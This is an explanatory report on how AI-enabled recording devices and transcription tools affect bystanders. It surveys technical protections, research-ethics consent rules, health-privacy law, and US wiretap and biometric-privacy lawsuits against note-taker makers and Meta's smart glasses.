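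A headset can also use its wearer's behaviour to identify bystanders. BystandAR, an earlier system that Al Aaraj and Markopoulou compare with their own, tracks the wearer's eyes and voice, treats the people the wearer looks at and talks to as subjects, and hides everyone else. It protected bystanders 98.1% of the time in a test with two people about two metres away. However, the test used a headset with eye tracking and depth sensors, which most phones lack.

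A wearer looking at someone doesn't mean that person has agreed to be recorded. In an example from Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, a wearer asks a stranger for directions, and the system leaves the stranger's face visible because the wearer is looking at them. The system would also have left Alice's face visible when a man secretly filmed her during their conversation, because she was plainly the subject of his video even though she hadn't agreed to be in it.

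Even when software blurs the right face, others may still recognise the person. BLINDSPOT uses a Gaussian blur, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours and which software can sometimes partly reverse. Covering the face with a solid block would be safer, and Al Aaraj and Markopoulou note that BLINDSPOT could do this. They also warn that AI models that interpret images may identify someone from clothes, body shape and surroundings.

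People who know the person don't need such a model to recognise them. Blurring the face of the woman recorded changing her clothes in front of her husband's glasses would hide her identity from a reviewer in Nairobi, but not from anyone who knew whose glasses they were. Her body would also still be visible. Blurring works much better for passers-by in the street than for people at home.

Bystanders usually can't tell that software has blurred them, so they may feel just as uneasy as they would without blurring. They may be right to worry, because workers who reviewed footage for Meta said the company's blurring sometimes failed.

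### What virtual backgrounds hide and leak

A virtual background in a video call removes everything except the caller from the picture but doesn't change the sound. The software runs on the caller's computer, so the other participants and any AI tool in the call receive the altered picture.

In *Seeing Through*, Weissberg, Hilgefort and colleagues (2025) examined how Zoom and MediaPipe, the software behind Google Meet's backgrounds, separate a person from the room. To run on older computers, both first shrink each frame from 1280 × 720 pixels to 256 × 144. A neural network then labels the parts that show the person, and the software enlarges the result to fit the original frame. Each label therefore covers a block of 5 × 5 pixels. Where the edge of an arm runs through a block, a little of the room beside the arm stays visible.

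The researchers measured the leaks by filming 18 people in front of a green screen and combining the footage with ten rooms and six virtual backgrounds. During ordinary conversation, a median of 12% of the room became at least partly visible in Zoom and 23% in MediaPipe. When people stood up, the figures were 18% and 43%. Most leaks lasted less than 0.4 seconds, too briefly for other participants to make out much.

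Someone with a recording can collect these fragments. The researchers wrote a program that removed the virtual background and the caller from each frame and pieced together what remained. It recovered about a tenth of the leaked information from Zoom and a seventh from MediaPipe. In 240 videos made from 20 real calls, they could recognise 46 objects, such as a cabinet and some china on a window sill. This was fewer than one object for every five videos, though some rooms had little to recognise.

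In *Real or Virtual* (2022), Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues observed hardly any leaks when the camera was good and the caller moved slowly. Movement clearly matters, but a better camera is unlikely to solve the problem, because Weissberg and colleagues filmed in high resolution and still found leaks. They used a version of Zoom from the early 2020s, though, and newer versions may leak less.

These tests had one caller in each video, so they don't show what happens when someone else walks in behind the caller. In *The privacy protection effectiveness of the video conference platforms' virtual background*, a study plan, He and Lei (2021) expected other people in the home to appear at random when the software misjudged an outline. The software can also hide people who are meant to be seen. In *Virtual background issue of two people in same camera* (Janson, 2022), a thread on Zoom's user forum,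 someone complained that the software cut out either him or his wife when they sat together. Dave_Toth (2022), in *Only one person recognized in virtual background*, reported that his old computer had shown both people but his new one showed only one. A few forum posts from 2022 are weak evidence, but they suggest that the result can depend on the computer.

Hiding the partner behind a virtual background would protect him but harm the group, as would a filter that removes his voice. He could stand in full view of the camera while the facilitator saw only the woman in front of a beach. But banning virtual backgrounds would expose participants' bedrooms to the group. Better software would hide a second person and tell the facilitator that someone is there.

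For now, callers have to prevent leaks from virtual backgrounds themselves. Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, recommends preparing the room carefully before a call, according to *Attacking privacy leaks in virtual backgrounds*, a summary from his institute, BIFOLD. Callers can put away anything private or set up a physical screen behind them, which leaks nothing and also hides anyone who walks behind it.

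### Shutters and visible power cuts

One advantage of a physical barrier is that people can see it working. Many laptop owners put tape over their webcam because they don't trust its light, but forget to put the tape back after a call. Do and colleagues describe a cover that closes by itself, a film over the lens that stays opaque unless a current runs through it. The user presses a button to make the film transparent, and a sensor turns it opaque again when the webcam's light goes out. A hacker who switches on the camera but suppresses its light therefore gets a blank picture.

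Blocking sound is harder, so the same researchers built a microphone that shows when its power is cut. It runs on energy from light. Closing its clamshell case breaks an exposed wire at the hinge, which cuts the power and changes a patch on the device from green to magenta. In small experiments, 20 people trusted the webcam cover more than a manual one, and 16 trusted the microphone more than an ordinary smart speaker. But Do and colleagues concede that a dishonest maker could hide a power store in such a microphone to keep it running.

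They designed both devices for owners worried about remote spying, and they note that physical controls generally require the owner to act on a bystander's behalf. A guest could see from across a room that the microphone's case was closed, which is more convincing than a mute light. But these controls protect bystanders only while a device is idle. The woman in the bedroom needs her camera and microphone for the group, so the cover would be clear and the case open when her partner walked in.

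An automatic shutter could help in some of these moments. Do and colleagues mention experimental glasses that close a shutter over their camera in sensitive situations, so neither the wearer nor the bystander has to remember to act. People nearby can see the closed shutter, but they still depend on software to recognise a sensitive situation.

### What makers' policies leave to the owner

Makers of home cameras have adopted few of these ideas. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* examined the privacy policies of 20 makers of cameras and video doorbells, chosen from about 100 brands for their market share and range of products. The researchers read each policy by hand and scored how it treated owners and bystanders.

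| What the policy does | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the owner's control over their data | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledges that the product may record bystanders | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Offers bystanders a practical way to be informed or object | 0 | 8 | 12 |

According to the paper's text, only a minority of brands acknowledge bystanders, but its table lists 11 of 20 that do. That looks better than the 2 of 17 that Alshehri and colleagues found a few years earlier, although the two reviews covered different products and may have used different standards.

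An acknowledgement may be only a disclaimer. Google Nest got full marks for its acknowledgement because its policy tells owners that they, "not Nest", must comply with the law and may need to warn visitors or get their consent. SimpliSafe makes owners "solely responsible" for the legality of recordings. EZVIZ requires owners to guarantee that other people have approved the use of any information about them. None of these terms gives visitors someone at the company to complain to.

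Most of the policies also don't explain to owners when consent is necessary, how to ask for it or what to do if a visitor refuses. Many owners have told researchers that they only partly understand their own devices, which makes it hard for them to explain the devices to anyone else.

The researchers suggest that makers supply warning stickers and consent templates, turn on recording alerts by default, and let cameras mask neighbouring property or switch off at set times. With stickers and templates, the owner still has to explain the recording. Masking is more promising because a prompt during set-up could get the owner to block out the neighbour's windows in about a minute, without the neighbour having to do anything.

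## Consent rules for research studies and group care

Camera makers can leave it to owners to warn visitors, but researchers in the United States usually need an ethics board's approval before they study people. The board can demand protection for anyone who counts as a research subject. If the substance-use group in the bedroom example were part of a study, the woman would clearly be a subject, though her partner's status would be much less certain.

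### Whether the partner is a research subject

The Common Rule is the set of US regulations for research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. A support group that transcribes its sessions for its own notes is not doing research, so the rule does not protect the partner in that case. It is relevant to projects that record groups to study them, as Zhao and colleagues did for their robot.

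The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher does either of two things:

1. obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses it; or
2. obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information that identifies the person.

The partner talks to the woman and not to the researchers, so the first part probably leaves him out unless a facilitator on the research team speaks to him. The second part could include him. Read literally, it covers researchers who obtain the information, so recording his remark about the beer could be enough even if nobody analyses it.

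His remark is fairly clearly private. The rule counts behaviour as private if the person can reasonably expect "that no observation or recording is taking place", and most people expect that in their own bedroom. The case for treating it as private is weaker if he knows about the weekly session and the transcription tool.

It is harder to decide whether the remark identifies him. Under the rule, researchers must know who he is or be able to find out "readily". The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, explained "readily" in *Protection of Third Party Information in Research* (2001), a set of recommendations that never became policy. A full name, an address or a recognisable photograph identifies someone. A label such as "spouse" usually does not, even if a determined person could work out the spouse's name from the participant's. By this standard, a transcript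 that attributes the remark to "male voice" would probably not identify him, but it would if the woman answered him by name.

NIH did not discuss voices. Mandal and colleagues warn that speaker verification could identify people in therapy recordings, so a review board could reasonably treat the audio as identifiable and the transcript as not. If the audio were then deleted, the partner might no longer have a claim to be a research subject.

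Support groups also discuss people who are not there. NIH's view was that background information a participant gives about relatives is generally not private. In *Are third parties due protection*, Levine, who co-chaired a federal working group on the question, gives the example of her father's heart attack. Asking how it shaped her own experience is very different from asking her to provide his medical record. By the same reasoning, the woman can tell the group that her partner drinks without making him a subject. His own remark is different because he made it in private and nobody chose to report it.

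Most official advice concerns the first situation. The National Human Research Protections Advisory Committee's *Clarification of the Status of Third Parties When Referenced by Human Subjects* (2002) advises that mentioning someone in research records does not by itself make that person a subject, and leaves the decision to the ethics board. The board should consider how much information the researchers collect, how sensitive it is, whether they can hide the person's identity, and how treating that person as a subject would affect the original participant. The committee was addressing what participants say about others, not what a microphone picks up, but its factors apply well to the bedroom case. The remark is sensitive, but it is short and easy to remove, and involving the partner could harm the woman.

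*Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) summarizes a workshop held by the Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees the Common Rule. One speaker described researchers who wanted to film people with dementia in the dining room of an assisted-living home, and asked whether visitors, passers-by and staff were third parties too. The answer matters because no federal regulation requires researchers to protect third parties who are not subjects. NIH nevertheless advised researchers to keep information about any identifiable person confidential, whether or not that person is a subject.

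### The father who objected to a questionnaire

The best-known dispute about third parties began at Virginia Commonwealth University in the summer of 1998. According to *Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration* (2003), an article for ethics boards, the father of a young woman in a twin study opened an envelope from the university and found a questionnaire about her parents and her twin. He complained that the study was in effect enrolling the rest of the family without their consent. OHRP's workshop summary, evidently describing the same survey, says it asked for potentially sensitive details about parents' physical characteristics and mental health.

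Amber reported in *Case at VCU Brings Ethics To Forefront* that in January 2000 OHRP's predecessor ordered the university to halt all research on human subjects. The American Society of Human Genetics' *ASHG Family Medical History and Privacy Advisory Statement* (2000) confirms that the father's complaints prompted the investigation that led to the suspension. The suspension affected more than a thousand studies.

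Amber reported that the university's studies were reinstated by the end of the month, but federal supervision lasted longer. An outside board took over reviewing new studies and reviewed the old ones again, according to VCU News' *OPRR approves VCU’s revised MPA*. The university also had to send the government quarterly reports until regulators closed the case that December, according to VCU News' *OHRP lifts restrictions on human subjects research at VCU* (2000).

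The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The article for ethics boards says that regulators upheld the father's complaint, and quotes a physician, Dale Hammerschmidt, who understood them to have treated the father as a research subject. But Amber reported that the regulators gave administrative reasons for the suspension. The suspension was also a regulator's action, not a court ruling, and both NIH and the advisory committee later rejected the idea that every relative a participant describes is a subject. The case does establish that a third party's complaint can lead regulators to examine a whole university's ethics review.

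Some researchers stopped collecting information about relatives, according to VCU News' *National forum will debate 'third party' research data* (2001). Lenn Murrelle, co-director of the twin registry at VCU, feared that requiring every relative's consent would stifle important research. He pointed out that family histories had been essential in showing that a woman's risk of breast cancer is higher if it runs in her family. Critics replied that a relative's medical or behavioural history is private no matter who supplies it.

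The partner in the bedroom has a stronger claim than the father in one respect, because the recording contains his own speech, while the father was described in his daughter's answers. His claim is weaker in another respect, because the twin study was designed to collect information about parents, while a study of support groups doesn't need his remarks about the fridge.

### When a board may waive consent

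Even if the partner is a subject, the researchers may not need his consent. Hammerschmidt advised boards to state three findings explicitly when they waive consent: the research carries no more than minimal risk, getting consent from everyone affected is impracticable, and waiving it will not compromise their rights and welfare. Minimal risk is roughly the risk people face in ordinary life. The current Common Rule also allows a waiver only if the researchers could not practicably do the study without the information in identifiable form.

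That last condition is hard to meet for a study that wants to keep the partner's words, because the study could be done without them. A board could more easily approve a plan to delete his speech as soon as anyone notices it. The risk is harder to judge, since the board has to decide before he has said anything. A remark about beer is probably harmless to him, but he might mention a crime or a diagnosis.

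Whether it is practicable to get consent depends on who walks in. Researchers can't get advance consent from an unexpected visitor, but they could ask a man who lives in the home. Asking him, however, would reveal that the woman attends a substance-use group. At the OHRP workshop, the psychologist David Lounsbury suggested that boards consider whether seeking a third party's consent could harm the original participant. NIH recommended approaching third parties through the participant if the two trust each other, and otherwise perhaps through the researcher. Neither approach is safe if the man is violent and doesn't know about the group.

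Ethics boards have a lot of discretion here. Cynthia Dunn, a consultant who had worked for a commercial ethics board, said that the same board could decide the same issue differently on different days. NIH advised researchers who unexpectedly collect private information about a third party to go back to their board during the study. A waiver applies only to the research rules, so state laws on recording conversations still apply.

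### Studies that record everyday life

Psychologists have dealt with bystanders' voices for more than two decades in studies using the Electronically Activated Recorder, or EAR. Participants wear it on their clothes, and it switches on at intervals to record short samples of the sound around them. *The Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, a review article, describes the result as "an acoustic log of a person's day".

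Manson and Robbins (2017), in *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, tested a version of the recorder for California, where everyone in a private conversation must agree to a recording. For three days, students wore an iPod that recorded 30 seconds of every 12.5 minutes, except between midnight and six in the morning, for a total of just over two hours of sound per student. A bystander's four-second remark would have had about a 4.5% chance of being at least partly recorded, whereas a session transcriber picks up any such remark made while its microphone is on.

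The students also wore a 5.5-centimetre button with a picture of a microphone and the words "This conversation may be recorded". The researchers' lawyers considered this enough notice that anyone who kept talking had passively consented. If someone was uncomfortable, the student was supposed to pause the recorder or take it off.

Afterwards, the students could listen to their samples in private and delete any before the researchers heard them. On average they deleted 1.1%, and at least half deleted nothing. Demiray, Mehl and Martin (2018), in *Conversational Time Travel*, report even fewer deletions among 51 spouses of people with breast cancer, who removed one file of more than 9,000. These figures are weak evidence of bystanders' wishes, because only the participants could delete anything.

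In both studies, researchers analysed only what participants said. The recordings still contained other people's voices, and Demiray and colleagues listened to every file to decide whether the participant was speaking. A human coder can leave a bystander's words out of the transcript, but an AI tool that transcribes a recording before separating the speakers will include them.

Manson and Robbins compared their results with an earlier study of 96 students in a state where one person's consent is enough. Those students had no button. The first three rows show participants' own ratings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("a great deal").

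| | With the button | Without the button |
|---|---|---|
| People nearby were aware of the recorder | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| The recorder influenced their behaviour | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| The participant talked to them about it | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Recorded conversations that mentioned the study | 1.9% | 1.3% |

Manson and Robbins see the last row as evidence that the button made people more aware of the recording. But participants did not rate the people around them as more aware, and participants thought they had talked about the recorder less. The two studies were also about ten years apart and recruited students differently, so the button may not have caused the small rise in conversations about the study.

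Only 6 of the 72 students who completed the study described bad reactions to the button, such as friends' discomfort or strangers' stares, and those six did not report whether they then stopped recording. Manson and Robbins acknowledge that some strangers may have avoided the students because of the button. Nobody asked the bystanders whether they had seen the button, understood it or agreed to anything, so the study measured their awareness only through the students' reports and did not measure their consent.

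Newer studies record far more. In *Benchmarking Mental Health Status Using Passive Sensor Data* (Kilshaw, Boggins and colleagues, 2024), adults in Utah wore an audio recorder during all their waking hours for a week. Staff phoned every evening to ask whether participants wanted to delete any part of that day's recording. The researchers excluded people in relationships with recent physical violence, partly because therapists and doctors on the team might have had to report it to the authorities. Excluding them avoids one danger of recording a violent partner at home, but it leaves the people most at risk out of the research.

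In an Oxford project with body-worn cameras, participants must explain the camera to family members and others they live with and get their spoken permission before recording, according to *Generation of a Free-Living Ground-Truth Validation Dataset for Wearable Measures*. They also carry an information card for members of the public who ask. Although live-in partners are asked beforehand, they may not want to disappoint the participant by refusing.

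### What health-privacy law covers in group therapy

HIPAA is the main federal privacy law for care groups that are not part of a study. In group therapy, patients necessarily learn health information about one another. According to Health Information Compliance Alert's *Know This About HIPAA and Group Therapy*, the government office that enforces HIPAA treats this as disclosure for treatment, which needs no written authorisation. If a patient agrees to join the group, it is normally reasonable to infer that they do not object.

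That inference does not extend to the partner, because the other members never agreed to speak in front of him. HIPAA also lets a provider share a patient's information with relatives involved in that patient's care. This might allow the provider to share the woman's information with him, but not the other members' information, because he has no part in their care.

HIPAA binds "covered entities", which are health insurers, clearinghouses that process health data and most health-care providers. It also binds companies that handle patients' information on their behalf, such as the maker of a clinic's transcription tool. It does not bind the members of a care group, who are patients, or a relative who overhears them. If one member's partner overhears another member's story and repeats it to friends, the partner has not violated HIPAA. The clinic may not have violated it either, because HIPAA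 permits incidental disclosures if the provider took reasonable precautions, such as telling members to wear headphones.

Many peer-support groups fall outside HIPAA because no health-care provider runs them. A separate federal regulation further protects the records of many substance-use treatment programmes, but it too governs record holders, not a partner listening in a bedroom. Members of either kind of group rely on a promise of confidentiality that the partner never made.

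If a clinic puts the transcript in the woman's file, HIPAA protects the partner's remark as part of her record. She has a right to see the file, but he generally does not.

### What a consent form could say about people at home

Consent forms can easily overlook bystanders. *Applying a Digital Health Checklist and Readability Tools to Improve Informed Consent* examined the form for a study with a wearable microphone and found that it did not mention that the device might record other people. A form for an AI-recorded support group would have to tell participants at least the following:

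- While a participant's microphone is on, the tool records and transcribes anyone it picks up, including people who live with the participant.
- Staff will delete other people's words within a stated time. Until then, the form should name everyone who can read or hear them, including the tool's maker.
- People in other members' homes may overhear what a participant tells the group, and neither health-privacy law nor the group's rules bind them.
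- If someone comes in, the facilitator may move the participant to the waiting room without explaining why.
- Staff may have to report some things they hear, such as child abuse, even if the speaker is not in the group.

The form could also ask participants to tell the adults they live with about the recording, as in Oxford. This should be a request, not a condition of joining, because some participants cannot safely tell anyone. Staff could discuss it privately with each participant before the first session, when they also check how she will keep her room private.

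The woman's signature shows that she understood all this, but it does not give her partner's consent or oblige him to keep the other members' secrets. It also does not settle how much say he should have over a microphone in his own bedroom. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection*, a review of devices that detect cardiac arrest, raised a similar question about partners at home and found that the literature had not covered it.

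A form could give a contact address for anyone who thinks the tool has recorded them. But if a woman's partner asked staff to remove his words, even a reply that they had been deleted would confirm that she attends the group. Staff would do better to delete bystanders' speech routinely, without waiting for a request.

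## United States law on recording without consent

Laws on recording conversations apply even to a support group that does no research and so needs no ethics board. The federal Wiretap Act requires the consent of only one person in the conversation. About a dozen states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, require all-party consent, meaning everyone in a private conversation must agree. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* lists Texas, New York and Washington, DC among the places where one person's consent is enough, and notes that federal law does not override stricter state rules.

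An online group can have members in several states. In Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the state's all-party rule to calls that a brokerage had recorded in Georgia, a one-party state, with Californians on the line. A programme with even one member in an all-party state would be safest following the stricter rule for everyone.

Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that, under the federal rule, one person's consent does not make a recording lawful if its purpose is to commit a separate crime or tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue). For example, someone who records a conversation to blackmail the other person could not rely on their own consent.

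### What makes a conversation confidential

California's all-party rule is section 632 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA). It protects "confidential communications", whether people are speaking in person or over a device. In Flanagan v. Flanagan (2002), the state's supreme court held that a conversation is confidential if someone in it reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it, even if the subject isn't secret. People can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, which helps explain why so many of the cases are in California.

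Two people talking in their own bedroom would normally meet this test. The partner's case is weaker if he can hear the group through the laptop and knows that its microphone is on.

In August 2025 a federal judge in California accepted that a customer could expect privacy even when ordering a pizza, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). A year later, another judge found that several people suing the note-taking company Otter.ai had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). Plaintiffs therefore have to describe the conversation and its setting as well as the recording.

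Both the federal law and section 632 cover only intentional recording. In People v. Superior Court (Smith) (1969), the California Supreme Court held that the person must want to record a confidential conversation or be substantially certain that the equipment will do so. Switching on a recorder that happens to pick up such a conversation is not enough. This requirement is a serious obstacle for bystanders, because most devices record them by accident.

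### The partner's words under each rule

Whether the partner has a claim depends on whom he is talking to. The table covers cases where he expects privacy and a court considers the recording intentional.

| What he does while the woman's microphone is on | One-party rule | All-party rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her about the beer in the fridge | Lawful, because she agreed to the transcription | Unlawful without his consent |
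| Says something to the group | Lawful, because the members agreed | Unlawful without his consent |
| Talks to his brother on his own phone | Unlawful, because neither man agreed | Unlawful, because neither man agreed |

In the last case, he is on a call in the room and is not talking with the woman or the group. She is not a party to the call, so her consent doesn't count. The one-party rule therefore protects him more than it would if he were speaking to her.

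Even in the first case, he could argue that she agreed only to a transcript of the group, not of her conversations at home. That argument would probably fail if she knew her microphone was on. If he speaks to the group, he knows other people can hear him. He may still have a claim in California if he didn't know about the transcription, since the test covers recording as well as overhearing.

Intention is harder to show. A facilitator who did not expect someone's partner to walk in did not intend to record him. If the partner comes in every week and the facilitator leaves the tool running, the recording is much harder to call an accident. The tool's maker must know that its software will eventually record somebody's partner, but it is uncertain whether a court would consider such general knowledge enough to show intention.

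Wiretap law gives little protection to the other members, whom he can hear through the laptop's speaker. The federal Act covers people who use a device to intercept a conversation, and he is only overhearing one from his bedroom, so he probably would not break it even if he stayed for the whole session.

### When a software maker counts as an outside listener

Section 631 of CIPA separately prohibits intercepting communications in transit. It does not apply to participants, because a person cannot eavesdrop on their own conversation. The section therefore does not cover a company that makes transcription software if the software is only a participant's tool, like a tape recorder. If the company counts as a third party, it needs everyone's consent.

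Courts in California use two tests to decide whether a company is an eavesdropper. Under the "extension" approach, a company qualifies only if it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the "capability" approach, it is enough that the company could do so. If the support group's contract lets the tool's maker train its models on the transcripts, but the maker has never done this, the maker would be an eavesdropper only under the capability approach.

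*Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes a ruling of 17 November 2025 that used the capability test. The defendant, Invoca, sells software that records customers' phone calls and turns them into searchable transcripts and reports. The judge noted that the plaintiff had alleged both capability and actual use, so the claim might have gone ahead under either test.

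A federal case in Illinois had the opposite outcome. The plaintiff alleged that the phone company RingCentral had used AI to transcribe and analyse calls to dental clinics without callers' knowledge. She sued only under the federal Act, which exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of their business. On 13 January 2026 the judge dismissed the claim because AI analysis was central to the service RingCentral sold. Using the calls to refine its AI was "at minimum incidental" to that service, according to Inside Class Actions. A company that trains AI on conversations can therefore be an eavesdropper under California law but be acting in the ordinary course of business under federal law. The dismissal left the plaintiff free to try again.

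A facilitator gains little if the tool's maker is not an eavesdropper, because Section 632 bans anyone, including a participant, from recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. The section also fits the partner's case better, because he makes his remark to the woman in person, not over a network.

### Suits over note-takers and voice agents

Most lawsuits over AI transcription have not gone past a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the plaintiffs would have no case even if all their allegations were true. A judge who denies the motion has not decided whether the allegations are true.

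| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Latest step by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor v. ConverseNow | An AI assistant intercepted and recorded a call to Domino's | Judge refused to dismiss, August 2025 |
| Valencia v. Invoca | Software recorded and analysed customers' calls | Judge refused to dismiss, November 2025 |
| Lisota v. Heartland Dental | RingCentral's AI transcribed calls to dental clinics | Judge dismissed the federal claim, January 2026 |
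| In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation | A note-taker recorded meetings without everyone's consent | Judge let the main claims proceed, August 2026 |
| Chamberlain v. Granola | A note-taker transcribed meetings invisibly | Plaintiff filed in July 2026; no ruling |
| Thompson v. SoundHound AI | A voice agent took a Chipotle customer's call and kept her data | Plaintiff filed in state court; no ruling |

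The Otter.ai litigation is the closest to the bedroom example. It began with the complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), filed on 15 August, and now combines four suits. The plaintiffs allege that Otter's assistant joined online meetings and transcribed people who had not agreed, and that Otter used their words to train its models. Otter replied that it only provides a service to the meeting's host and that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete harm. Its privacy policy leaves it to customers to get other people's consent, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026).

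In August 2026, in a lawsuit against Otter.ai, Judge Eumi Lee ruled that recording, transcribing and keeping private conversations without consent was a plausible injury. According to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026), she let the main claims under federal, California and Illinois law go ahead. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs could argue Otter was a third-party eavesdropper because they had plausibly alleged that it used conversations to develop its own products.

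Nobody has yet proved that Otter did what the plaintiffs allege, so Wealth Solutions Report's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became a Liability* goes too far in saying the decision held that the maker of a note-taker can be a "liable eavesdropper". The article also reports that Lee found the crime-or-tort exception plausible, which would explain why the federal claim went ahead even though the hosts had agreed to the recording.

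That exception may not hold up later. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) points out that the federal appeals court for the western states requires a criminal or tortious purpose beyond the recording itself. If the only wrong is the recording, one person's consent is enough under federal law. The paper discusses the Granola suit but was written before Lee's ruling became known.

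Granola's software takes sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers, so no assistant appears in the list of participants. The complaint, filed on 30 July 2026, quotes the company's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark as notice, but customers have to turn them on. On some plans, Granola also uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out, and other people in the meeting can't opt out themselves. Granola says that it does not save audio. If so, no recording of the partner's voice would be kept, but his words would still be in the transcript.

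If the woman in the bedroom example herself ran an invisible note-taker on her laptop, it would transcribe the other members' stories without the facilitator seeing it. Her consent alone would satisfy federal law, but in California she would need everyone's consent.

Visible note-takers give participants somewhat more control. The law firm MoFo notes that some let everyone in a meeting pause the transcription, while others leave the settings to the host. The partner, who is not in the meeting, cannot control either kind.

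The suits over voice agents concern callers, who at least know that they are talking to a business. The woman who called Chipotle heard a notice that the call would be recorded, but she argues that it did not tell her that SoundHound, an outside company, would keep her words to improve its AI. If courts accept this argument, a support group facilitator who announces "we are recording" may not have obtained valid consent for the tool's maker to use the transcript for its own purposes. Two suits in California state courts concern medical visits, which are closer to a support group. According to Farley and Saladrigas, patients allege that doctors recorded their visits with AI tools without permission, and that the tools' notes falsely stated that the patients had consented.

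A transcript can also become evidence for someone who was not there. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes a meeting transcript that kept running after Ms Waninger had left the call. In it, a participant hoped that a candidate to replace her would be a "relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination on 12 August 2026, alleging that she had lost her job because of her gender. If staff had deleted everything said after she left, she would have had less evidence. This is an argument against a rule that would delete bystanders' speech in every setting, though it is a weak argument for keeping such speech in a support group.

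### The suits against Meta over its glasses

Two buyers of Meta's smart glasses, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu, sued Meta and its eyewear partner Luxottica in federal court in California on 4 March 2026. Their complaint drew on the Swedish investigation into the workers in Nairobi who reviewed footage from the glasses. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), they alleged false advertising, fraud and breach of contract, because Meta had marketed the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". Meta's defence relies on its terms of service.

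Claims like these are for customers. The woman whose husband's glasses filmed her changing clothes appears in the complaint, but she had bought nothing and relied on no advertisement, so the plaintiffs added a class of bystanders on 31 August 2026. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that dozens of consumers had joined the suit by then.

According to the new complaint, quoted in Hong's *‘Feeding the beast’* (2026), even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data". Harrison Dupré quotes a broader allegation that no bystander had any chance to agree to Meta reviewing and labelling the footage. Meta told Hong that it disagreed with the allegations and would fight them. Neither Hong nor Harrison Dupré reports a ruling on the bystanders' claims.

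Meta's terms of service are a much weaker defense against people who never accepted them. But a court may hesitate to treat bystanders as one class, because a woman undressing at home has an obvious expectation of privacy and a man walking past a wearer in the street has little. It would also have to decide how to establish whose face was in the footage. Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg see the case as a test of whether privacy law adequately protects people who do not use a device, according to Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*.

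Users of Meta's smart glasses have sued too. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) reported in September that some allege the glasses captured intimate footage of them and exposed it to reviewers abroad. In October, a wearer alleged that his glasses had recorded several conversations without his saying the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*.

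If his allegation is true, one-party consent is harder to establish, because nobody in those conversations chose to start a recording. Meta could argue that he consented in advance, since its voice privacy notice covers accidental activations, but in an all-party state it would still need the other speakers' consent. The parties would also dispute whether Meta intended to record, because a false activation is by definition a mistake. The plaintiffs could reply that the recording is intentional if Meta expects such mistakes and keeps the recordings.

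### Voiceprints and face scans in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, protects measurements that can identify a person, including voiceprints and scans of face geometry. A private company must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release before it starts. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it broke the law intentionally or recklessly.

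The Act's application depends on whether software measures a voice or face in a way that could identify someone. An ordinary recording is not a voiceprint, and the Act excludes photographs. In June 2026 a federal judge in California refused to end an Illinois woman's suit against Meta because it was still in dispute whether the company's software took such measurements, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. The Otter.ai plaintiffs make a similar claim. So do people suing another note-taking company, Fireflies.ai, who allege that its speaker-recognition feature made voiceprints of participants without their consent.

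A tool that only transcribes the partner's remark would probably not violate the Act, but one that learns to recognise his voice, so that it can label him "Speaker 2" every week, might. Speaker verification could keep him out of the transcript, but it also has to measure his voice to compare it with the woman's sample. A designer could reduce the risk by running the comparison on the woman's laptop and deleting the result immediately. In Barnett v. Apple (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected claims over fingerprints and face scans because customers stored them on their own devices and Apple did not hold them.

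In these cases, consent is the clearest difference between bystanders and account holders. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that Meta defeated a suit over voiceprints on its messaging platforms in September 2026 because the plaintiff had agreed to its use of his data when he opened his account. The partner has no account with the maker of the transcription tool and has signed nothing, so the company could not use this defence against him. The woman's agreement would not help the company either, because BIPA requires a release from the person whose voice it measures or that person's legally authorised representative.

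A company has no easy way to get a written release from someone who walks into a bedroom. It could avoid needing one by not making voiceprints, but then it would lose a way to detect that person.

### California's SB 1130 and bills in other states

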